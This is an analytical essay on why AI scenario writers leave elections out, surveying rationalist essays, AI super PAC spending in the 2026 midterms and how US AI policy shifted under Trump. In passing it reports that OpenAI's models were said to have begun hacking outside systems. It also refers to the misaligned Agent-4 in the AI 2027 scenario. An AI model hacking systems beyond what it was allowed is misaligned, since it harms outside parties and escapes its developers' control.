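| AI Futures Project, both scenarios | Philosophy, computing, mathematics, forecasting | Unimportant | Absent or in the background |

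Leaving out CFG, two cases fit and two don't, which is no better than chance. Even a perfect fit would have proved little with only four exercises. If two of the four give elections an important role, there are six possible pairs, so chance alone would pick both of the politically trained teams one time in six. With three exercises by politically trained teams and three by others, a perfect fit would happen by chance only one time in twenty.

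The cases are also a biased sample. "Imagine" is an obvious example because it includes an election, and political professionals may have written other AI scenarios that don't. A proper test would select scenarios by their authors' backgrounds before checking what is in them. It would also separate civil servants from campaigners. Cass-Beggs's career was in policy, and a person can spend 25 years advising governments without having to think about how they get elected. If only campaign experience counts, "Imagine" is the only case left on the political side.

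### Clients, readers and purposes

Each of these cases has at least one other explanation. New Consensus wants a huge public building programme, and a story in which voters demand one is a natural way to promote it. An engineer with the same goal might have written the same plot. *Plan A* also promotes a programme, but it is written for US policymakers who are already in office or soon will be, so its authors had less need to describe how anyone wins an election.

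The client may explain the omission at the Ottawa workshop better than the authors' training does. The workshop took place three days after Canada's prime minister called an election. Officials are expected to be especially careful about appearing partisan during a campaign, and a session on how AI policy might depend on who won would have been awkward for the department that serves the prime minister. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't mention this, and the workshop might well have used the same variables outside a campaign.

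There is direct evidence that the intended readers affected what went into *Plan A*. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the team moved the galaxy auctions out of the main text because it worried that "fancy Washington policymakers" would find them weird. The team also gave the essay first to Axios, an outlet with many readers in Washington. It may not have removed enough for that audience. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario doubted that politicians know or care about "acausal trade", a theory of how agents might cooperate without any contact, and wondered who the piece was for. Authors who moved material out of the main text to suit their readers could have left out party politics for the same reason, however much they knew about it.

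In Intelligence Rising, the game format may have mattered more than the designers' training. Someone has to play the American government, and the game covers enough years for that government to come up for election. A computer scientist running such a game has to deal with elections, but could leave them out of a written story.

An earlier belief could also explain both the training and the omission. A student who believes that AI will matter more than anything governments do has a reason to study computer science, and later a reason to choose technical axes. The degree and the choice of axes would then be correlated even if the degree had no influence on the scenario. Organisers could test whether training has an effect by giving several teams the same client, reader and brief, assigning a political scientist to half of them at random, and counting how many of each group's scenarios would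 end differently if the other party won.

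## The view that AI strategists avoid party politics on purpose

Scenario authors may also leave party politics out on purpose, for one of two reasons. Some believe that party politics distorts thinking and that good analysts stand apart from it. This belief is part of their self-image and could lead them to ignore elections even in private. Others follow politics closely and omit it only from what they publish, because naming a party could lose them readers or access to officials.

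### Three essays on staying out of politics

People who trace this self-image to its sources usually cite three blog posts. The oldest is *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI who later founded LessWrong. He argues that political disputes set off instincts from a time when being on the wrong side could get a person killed. People then treat arguments as soldiers, defending every argument for their own side and attacking every argument for the other.

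Yudkowsky's example is a standard puzzle from AI research about reasoning with exceptions. The premises are that Quakers are pacifists, that Republicans are not, and that Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The question is whether Nixon was a pacifist. Yudkowsky complains that the puzzle distracts students from the logic and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice in "Politics is the Mind-Killer" is narrower than the title suggests. He advises people making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from current politics, and people making a political point to use a historical example like Louis XVI. He calls politics an important subject and writes, "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical". He objects to gratuitous digs at the other party. The 2028 election is part of the subject in a scenario about who controls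 AI in 2029, so the essay gives no reason to leave it out. In 2023, Yudkowsky called on governments in *Time* magazine to stop large AI training runs worldwide.

A cautious author could still find some support in the essay for avoiding party politics. Yudkowsky thinks people should apply their rationality to politics "individually", but he calls politics a terrible subject for discussing rationality unless everyone involved is already rational. Scenario writing is mostly group work, and a team might reasonably fear that an argument about Donald Trump would delay it.

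The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Long-dreaded politics post*, attributed a stronger view to Yudkowsky, describing him as seeing the American general election as a meaningless contest between Kang and Kodos, the aliens who run for president in *The Simpsons*. That view, if Yudkowsky held it, is separate from the claim in his essay, since a person can believe that elections matter enormously and also that arguing about them makes people stupid.

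The economist Robin Hanson published *Policy Tug-O-War* (2007) on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He pictures policy as a space with thousands or millions of dimensions, of which public debate covers only a few, such as whether taxes should be higher or lower. Each of those few is a rope with a crowd pulling at either end. Hanson argues that someone who wants to improve policy should pull a rope sideways, for example by changing what the government taxes while keeping the total the same. Few people will resist, and since few have thought about the idea, that person has a better chance of finding a real improvement. On the dimensions that the public already debates, Hanson thinks people should doubt that they know better than everyone else which way to pull.

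The phrase became "a sort of inspiring slogan" for changing policy, according to *Pulling the Rope Sideways*, a post that set out to test it. Hanson later offered the same advice as a remedy for polarisation in *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways*. The advice suited early AI policy because neither party had a position on how to test an AI system for deception.

But Hanson's advice is about which policies to propose, and his evidence makes it harder to justify forecasting without parties. He cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension, with members in two separate clumps, explains 85 per cent of the variation in votes in Congress. That gives reformers a reason to propose policies outside that dimension, but it also means forecasters can learn a great deal about how Congress will vote from the balance between the two clumps. Hanson also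 admits that a sideways proposal has more trouble winning support or attention, and a plan that needs a president to propose it and Congress to fund it needs both.

The third post is *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), from Scott Alexander's former blog, Slate Star Codex. Alexander's "mistake theorists" treat politics like medicine. They think the state is ill and everyone wants to cure it, but the doctors disagree about the diagnosis. His "conflict theorists" treat politics as a war between groups with opposed interests, in which debate does little more than clarify who is on which side. Mistake theorists care less about who wins on a particular issue than about maintaining the conditions in which the truth tends to win.

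A scenario writer who holds the first theory has a reason to vary how well informed a government is, but not which party runs it. *Plan A*, which Alexander helped to write, reflects much of this outlook, because trusted AI forecasters settle political arguments in its scenario. The mistake theorists Alexander describes similarly hope to save the world by making technocrats, politicians and voters smarter.

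Alexander already had doubts in 2018, however. He thought mistake theory was probably the more helpful of the two, but wrote that he was "less sure of myself than before". He added that it was looking less plausible that everyone in government is a good person who only needs the right facts. He also described a "hard" kind of conflict theory, in which problems come from clashes between different but comprehensible worldviews. A dispute over whether people should receive $1.6 million a year without working would fit that description.

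Richard Ngo, who later worked on AI governance at OpenAI, disputed Alexander's view that conflict theory was less helpful in *In defence of conflict theory* (2018). A harsher critic, the blogger Omniorthogonal (2018), accused Alexander of an "antipolitical stand" that denied the importance of political conflict and sometimes its existence. Omniorthogonal cited a passage containing the sentence "Nobody has any real policy disagreements". Alexander wrote that passage about a quarrel over women in the technology industry, so it is weak evidence about his politics in general.

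None of the three posts tells analysts to ignore elections. But they could have shaped a culture in which mentioning a party seems rude, because people absorb slogans more easily than the qualifications attached to them. People in that culture have never all agreed on this. Posts that link to Yudkowsky's essay include "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer" from 2012 and "Politics is an EA blindspot" from 2025 (EA is effective altruism).

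### Reasons to keep quiet in public

An author with no such scruples might still leave out party politics. If a scenario ended in disaster under a Republican president and in safety under a Democrat, many Republicans would stop reading, and those who continued would look for bias in the technical parts too. Democrats might like the scenario for the wrong reason and remember only that everyone dies under the other party.

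An author who wrote about party politics would also lose access to policymakers. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, while a Republican remains president until January 2029. Anyone who wants an AI law before then needs Democratic votes and, barring a veto override, the Republican president's signature.

Polarisation is the risk that worries strategists most, because it would outlast any one publication. Climate change is the usual example. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argued that many Republicans became sceptical about climate change partly because news coverage so often showed Democrats promoting the issue. Supporters of a lasting treaty to slow AI have a lot to lose if one party comes to see it as the other's project.

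Kokotajlo and colleagues say in *AI 2027* that they invented the company OpenBrain to avoid singling out an existing one. They could well have left the President unnamed for a similar reason, though their explanation concerns only the company. The group does think about how officials will react, as its treatment of the galaxy auctions in *Plan A* shows.

This is a good reason not to name a party, but a much weaker reason not to vary the government, since an author can do that without naming parties. *AI 2027* already has an "opposition party", and Intelligence Rising lets the presidency change hands during play. A writer could have the next president in *Plan A* believe that the agreement gave too much away to China, and then describe what happens to the chips in Mongolia.

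Readers might guess a fictional president's party even if the scenario doesn't name it. In 2026, most Americans would associate a president who wants to race China and distrusts regulators with a particular party, and an obvious hint may annoy them more than naming the party would. Leaving the party out works better on issues that divide each party internally. Either party could nominate someone who fears AI more than China, so a president with that view doesn't suggest one party over the other.

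### What the charity rule forbids

Many American research groups have a legal reason for caution. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts charities from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, a charity may not intervene in a political campaign for or against any candidate for public office, including by publishing statements. A charity that breaks the rule can lose its exemption.

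The rule concerns candidates, however, so charities can still discuss elections and policy. The Internal Revenue Service judges each case on its facts. Its 2007 guidance lists signs that a statement about an issue is really about a candidate. These include naming a candidate, approving or disapproving of that person's position, publishing close to the vote, mentioning the election, and choosing an issue that divides the candidates.

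A scenario in which a fictional president takes office in 2033 and withdraws from a treaty shows almost none of those signs, because it involves no real candidate. Any charity's lawyer would object to a scenario published in October 2028 in which a real candidate wins and humanity dies out. But a charity can compare real candidates if it is even-handed. The Council on Foreign Relations, a 501(c)(3) organization, published a comparison of Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's foreign policy positions before the 2024 election.

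The rule therefore doesn't prevent anyone from using political turnover as an axis. It may still explain some omissions, because lawyers and managers often avoid legal activity that comes close to breaking a rule. But it can't explain them all, since CFG is based in Brussels and isn't subject to the American rule, and its ten endings don't mention a party either.

### Critics of apolitical AI safety

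The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made an early case against the self-image in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015). She was reviewing William MacAskill's book on effective altruism for the *London Review of Books*, so her target was a movement rather than a scenario. She argues that the movement makes no effort to learn how power works "except to better align itself with it". In her account, its members treat the world as "a given" when they calculate how much good one more doctor or donation would do, assuming that everybody else carries on as before.

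Scenario writers make a similar assumption when they treat a government as a fixed actor. Srinivasan thinks one reason for the habit is that methods based on numbers tend to leave out whatever is hard to count. MacAskill could use the past careers of similar people to estimate that an Oxford student's going into Parliament would be worth £8 million. Nobody could do the same for a revolution, because there is no sensible way to put a probability on an unrecognisably different society.

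Srinivasan's argument, though, explains why the method neglects radical change better than it explains why AI scenarios neglect the 2028 election, because an election is much easier to quantify than a revolution. MacAskill's estimate shows that the movement was interested in electoral careers by 2015. However, Srinivasan reports that the careers quiz from 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, recommended that she become a consultant, and recommended politics only when she said she was bad at maths.

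Effective altruists took Srinivasan's review fairly well. A post on their forum, *thread for discussing critical review of doing good better*, called it some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time, while noting that she "clearly has a different world view from most of us". Srinivasan had conceded that nothing in the movement's principles rules out political causes, and that some members were already campaigning on factory farming and immigration.

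Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, criticize the field of AI safety itself in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*. They call its technical agenda "inadequate to address critical questions" and argue that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI. According to Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, this approach considers the risks of an AI system in the context of the broader social systems it belongs to. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) makes the same case and notes that the American standards agency and Britain's AI Safety Institute have both used the term.

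Adding an election to *AI 2027* would not satisfy these critics, who often mean something different by "politics" than the scenario writers' defenders do. Srinivasan wants attention to debt, war and exploited labour. In its account of a workshop that Lazar co-organised, Stanford Ethics in Society regrets that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups. A scenario could vary the president's party and still include no unions, courts or neighbourhoods fighting a data centre. A researcher could also write a good sociotechnical study of hiring software without mentioning who is in office.

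Supporters of a narrow technical agenda can reply on strategic grounds. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who accuses people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion) of deliberately confusing the survival of civilisation with who appears in AI-generated pictures. His complaint is unfair to Lazar and Nelson, who were concerned with future dangers as well as current ones. But it shows how quickly a wider agenda can acquire a party label, which is what strategists who stay quiet about party politics fear.

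Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a more practical criticism. It argues that a technical community raised the alarm about extinction before it had built a coalition that could turn public anger into political action. On this account, AI became a political issue anyway, and by staying out of politics the community left other people to decide what form the anger would take.

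Defenders can also reply that a team's public silence about politics doesn't prove that it ignores the subject. A team may discuss the 2028 candidates every week and publish none of it, as would be expected if its members followed Yudkowsky's advice to think about politics individually. Thomas Larsen has a background in advocacy, so he probably considered who might be president while working on *Plan A*.

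If strategists discuss party politics in private, they aren't ignorant of it, but this helps their readers little. An official who uses a published scenario to compare policies can't see the private discussion, and will rank the policies as if the government never changed. Private discussion should also influence the published recommendations. *Plan A* includes one precaution that may reflect it, building each side's data centres abroad, which works no matter who ends the deal. But an advisory group worried about the next president would probably also have said more about how to make the agreement hard to leave.

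### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Some people in AI strategy have been involved in elections for years, whatever their writings suggest. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022. A committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million to support him, but he lost the Democratic primary.

The sums were far larger in 2026. AI super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, takes that total from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. It covers two rival networks:

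- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million.
- **Public First** wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went on elections.

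The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, and about two-fifths of that went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

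Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and the candidates they supported don't divide neatly by party.

| Candidate supported | Race | Main AI backer | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | New York's 12th District, primary | Public First | About $15 million | Lost |
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group | $4.8 million | Lost |
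| Scott Singer (R) | Florida's 25th District | Public First | $857,426 | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,428 | Conceded |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $274,485 | Won |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future | $259,574 | Won |

In Florida, the network that wants more regulation supported the Republican, and the network that wants less regulation supported the Democrat. A forecaster who assumed that Republicans always favor lighter rules would have predicted the opposite.

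Overall, each side's spending does lean towards one party. According to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), groups in favour of AI development had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October. AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

People concerned with AI policy no longer stand outside elections, but the way they take part still reflects much of their old self-image. Both networks try to have friends in whichever party wins, which is closer to Hanson's advice than to ordinary partisanship. The donors are mostly executives and investors, so their spending is weak evidence of whether the few dozen people who write scenarios have changed their minds.

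The campaign also gave strategists new reasons to stay silent. In an analysis published five days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went on contested general election races. Observers told him that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed her industry-backed opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the two industries' money in competitive races went to losing candidates. This doesn't prove that the money hurt them, since a committee may spend most on allies who are already in trouble.

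### Party differences over AI

Voters in the two parties still agree on a good deal about AI. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that supporters of both parties share the concern. In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that supporters of both parties favoured a federal AI agency.

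Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, either. In mid-September, a New York Times/Siena poll found that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a week. Most people probably don't have a firm view, so question wording and the choice of respondents can decide the result. The October poll fits this reading, since few respondents thought either party had an advantage, although 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

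Partisan differences appear when people have to choose between priorities. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. *Plan A* asks Americans to make almost exactly this choice.

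Politicians are further apart than voters on at least one question. *Newsweek* scored every member of Congress from one (sceptic) to five (booster) on several AI issues. Rouhandeh reports mostly mixed results across party lines, but says that on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

These numbers partly support keeping quiet to prevent polarisation. Voters' agreement is worth protecting, and an analyst who blamed one party for the danger might damage it. But as the parties in Congress move apart, a scenario that leaves out who governs loses more information.

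## Whether a change of government changes AI policy

The more AI policy changes with the government, the more a scenario loses by leaving out who governs. The United States is the obvious test, because most of the scenarios take place largely there and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025, while AI was improving quickly. Trump cancelled some of Biden's AI policies within months and kept others. In 2026 he also changed his own AI policies a good deal, without a change of government.

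### What Trump reversed in 2025

Biden's main AI policy was Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. It required companies training the largest AI models to report safety test results and other information to the government, and it gave federal agencies a long list of tasks. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (*House Document 119-28*, a 2025 White House notice to Congress).

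Trump rescinded the AI order together with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The 2024 Republican platform had singled out the AI order for repeal, so the party had a view on it, though Trump may not have had a view on each of the 78 documents. Three days after the inauguration, he signed another order directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

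How much the companies' behaviour changed is less clear. The leading American developers went on testing their models, and agencies had already finished most of the tasks Biden gave them. But developers no longer had a legal duty to report to the government, which matters mainly when a company would prefer not to report. In *AI 2027*, for example, such a duty might have alerted the White House to Agent-4 before the leaked memo did.

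The second reversal concerned exports. Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, five days before he left office. According to the law firm Steptoe, the rule would have required licences to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. It would also have placed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run a model. Companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

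The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives the new government's two reasons for rescinding the rule: it would have burdened American companies, and it would have offended dozens of countries by treating them as "second-tier". Neither reason concerns letting China have more chips. On the same day, the bureau warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models, and advised them on how to stop smugglers diverting shipments. The government therefore loosened its policy towards third countries and tightened it slightly towards China in the same announcement.

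The diffusion rule never took effect, so the election prevented a change instead of causing one. The election may also have affected the rule's timing, because the outgoing administration issued it in its last week and would have had less reason to do so then if it had expected four more years.

The third case is harder to classify. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but still evaluate systems for safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It stayed within NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main contact in government for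 testing and joint research.

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed when it was renamed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* published a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation that welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". A month later, Carvao (2025) saw a "pivot between two competing visions", from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The advocacy group wanted the institute to survive, so it had a reason to stress continuity. But the institute did keep testing models, and a purely ideological purge would have closed it.

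### What stayed the same

Biden and Trump both wanted to stay ahead of China. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 made American leadership in AI its first objective. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 more bluntly declared a race for "global dominance" and listed 103 recommendations for winning it, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

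Trump also kept the main chip controls from Biden's government, which had barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. In April 2025 he extended the controls to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just within Biden's limits, but he let H20 sales resume that summer. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The offer excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

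This sequence of chip policies would have been hard to predict from the president's party, because the same president tightened the controls and then relaxed them twice within nine months. The change of president did make a difference, since Biden's restrictions had allowed none of the H200 sales, but it took almost a year to appear.

Government testing of models also continued and remained voluntary. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that led to a new framework for reviewing frontier models (the most capable ones). The framework was voluntary and confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks him to publish it. Later in June the Republican-controlled House Science Committee (2026)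 produced a bill to create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST. Such a law would protect government testing from the next president better than an executive order can.

| Policy | Under Biden | Under Trump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models | Compulsory under Executive Order 14110 | Revoked on the first day | Removed |
| Worldwide chip licences and controls on model weights | Issued in the last week, not yet in force | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Removed |
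| Advanced chips for China | Barred from 2022 | Kept, then the H200 allowed for approved buyers | Kept at first, later loosened |
| Testing of models | Voluntary, by the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary, by CAISI | Kept, with a more commercial remit |
| Lead over China | A stated aim | A stated aim | Kept |
| International rules | Joined a declaration on AI risk in 2023 | Rejected global governance in 2026 | Reversed |

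The last row refers to the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries signed at a summit in Britain in November 2023. In February 2026, the American delegation to a successor summit in India argued for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

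This pattern only partly fits the convergence argument. Rivalry with China kept both presidents to the same goal, but it didn't settle whether developers should have to report their tests, which allies could buy chips, or whether to negotiate international rules. The plans in *Plan A* differ on these kinds of choices.

### How the same president changed course

In early 2026 Trump's AI policy was still mainly deregulatory. In March the White House released a framework that focused on overriding state AI laws and included a few federal child-safety measures. According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Politico, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were complaining by the end of June about an improvised crackdown that they thought worse than anything Biden had proposed.

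Trump's speeches took a different course. In mid-September the heads of several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, called for slower development. Trump blamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis*. The same week he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, in a post quoted by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*. On 25 September, Gold (2026) reported in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and noted that even Xi Jinping took a different position.

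Four days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his name for AI) with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX). The best account is Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means it isn't legally binding. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" but doesn't specify any. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

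Trump had called AI safety warnings a conspiracy, but through the Accord he asked companies to hire safety auditors. The Accord is close to the voluntary commitments Biden obtained from seven AI companies three years earlier, in July 2023, which included a promise to have outsiders test their models before release. By that September, all of the Accord's six companies except xAI had signed Biden's commitments. Biden then made part of the arrangement compulsory through Executive Order 14110. Trump cancelled the compulsory part and, with the Accord, returned to a voluntary arrangement.

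The follow-up was more concrete. In early October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of an AI task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and was also meant to prevent excessive rules (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). On 3 December its leaders and the companies agreed on dates for four of the Accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The Accord remains non-binding, so a company that missed a date would not be breaking the law.

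Relations with China changed as well. Seven months after Trump's delegation in India rejected global governance of AI, his government announced a bilateral dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that September. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America noted that no written statement included this. Biden's officials had already held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A bilateral dialogue is easier to reconcile with "sovereignty" than a global body, so Trump may have seen no contradiction.

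### Incidents, voters and the change of course

In an account of the signing, Basu presents the Accord as a response to "the most alarming run" of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. AI capabilities were also rising. Earlier that month, as Hashim and colleagues note, Anthropic had reported that AI was leading over 25 per cent of its research and development.

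Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior members of the administration had met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, so the meetings were under way while Trump was still dismissing the warnings in public. This fits the convergence argument and suggests that a scenario author could derive some of the policy from the incidents alone.

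An election was also five weeks away. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas and a strong supporter of Trump, was in a tight race. He reversed his position and urged state regulators to stop issuing new permits for data centres (Leubsdorf, 2026, *Trump's adamant AI stance*). Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (ABC News, 2026) describes a wider gap between the president and his party. Three days after the signing, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) found industry leaders bracing for a Democratic Congress.

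The timing fits both explanations, and no reporting shows which mattered more to Trump. The December deadlines also fit both, because they came after the vote, when Republican candidates no longer needed protecting and Trump knew he would face a hostile Congress.

If the incidents alone were enough to prompt a government response, a scenario such as *AI 2027* can move from a frightening discovery to a response without mentioning voters. But if the approaching election helped, the response depends on when the incidents happen. The same failures in the spring of 2025, more than eighteen months before the midterms, might have produced only a statement of concern. In that case, an election can change policy before anyone has voted and without changing who is president.

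### The midterm results

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to an Associated Press count cited by Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. From January the new majorities can investigate the administration, block its nominees, bargain over spending and pass bills.

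Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that the election will decide what happens to AI, even though most people did not base their votes on it. He expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that sets strict safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He was writing the morning after the election, when projections gave Democrats as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even with 56 seats Democrats would need four Republicans to join them.

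Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which on those projections means winning over eleven Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign instead, because he hates losing and may replace the advisers who led him to defeat. Landers (2026) reports in *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* that Trump promised both to use his veto and to work with the other party, so it is unclear whether he would sign.

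Basu had forecast the opposite in September, saying that consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable until early 2029 "regardless of who wins control of Congress". The Accord is consistent with that forecast because it regulates nothing. If a strong bill becomes law in 2027, Hashim will have been right that the midterms mattered. If Trump vetoes one, the presidency will have mattered more than Congress, but politics will still have affected the outcome. The result would support leaving elections out only if neither party's leaders pass much.

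Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, gives a reason to expect that third result in a comparison with social media, summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). After the 2016 election, politicians argued for years about regulating the platforms, but Congress never passed meaningful rules and left the job to judges and juries.

States and towns have moved faster. Newton counts at least 38 jurisdictions where voters approved bans or limits on data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned for an immediate moratorium and beat Abbott despite his late reversal. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data centre capacity.

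That figure matters for the technical axes because the speed of AI progress depends partly on computing power. A scenario that varies the speed of progress but leaves out elections may therefore omit one of its causes. The effect could be small, because companies can build in other states or abroad, and the analysts Revell cites expect AI investment to stay strong in 2027.

Chinese observers also expected American policy to change. *Who Pays for AI After the U.S. Midterm Elections?* (Zhou, 2026) presents an analysis by Gao Zihao, who predicts that Democratic gains will bring back Biden's systematic effort to contain Chinese technology through laws, export controls and alliances, alongside a limited security dialogue. If officials in Beijing read the results the same way, an American election could alter China's plans before American policy changes.

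### McGuire's forecast for 2028

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the next presidential race, although it was a "total nonfactor" in 2024. His argument in *The Coming AI Backlash* starts from two studies that found the capabilities of leading models doubling about every four months. At that rate, he writes, the best models will be 250 times more capable by the election.

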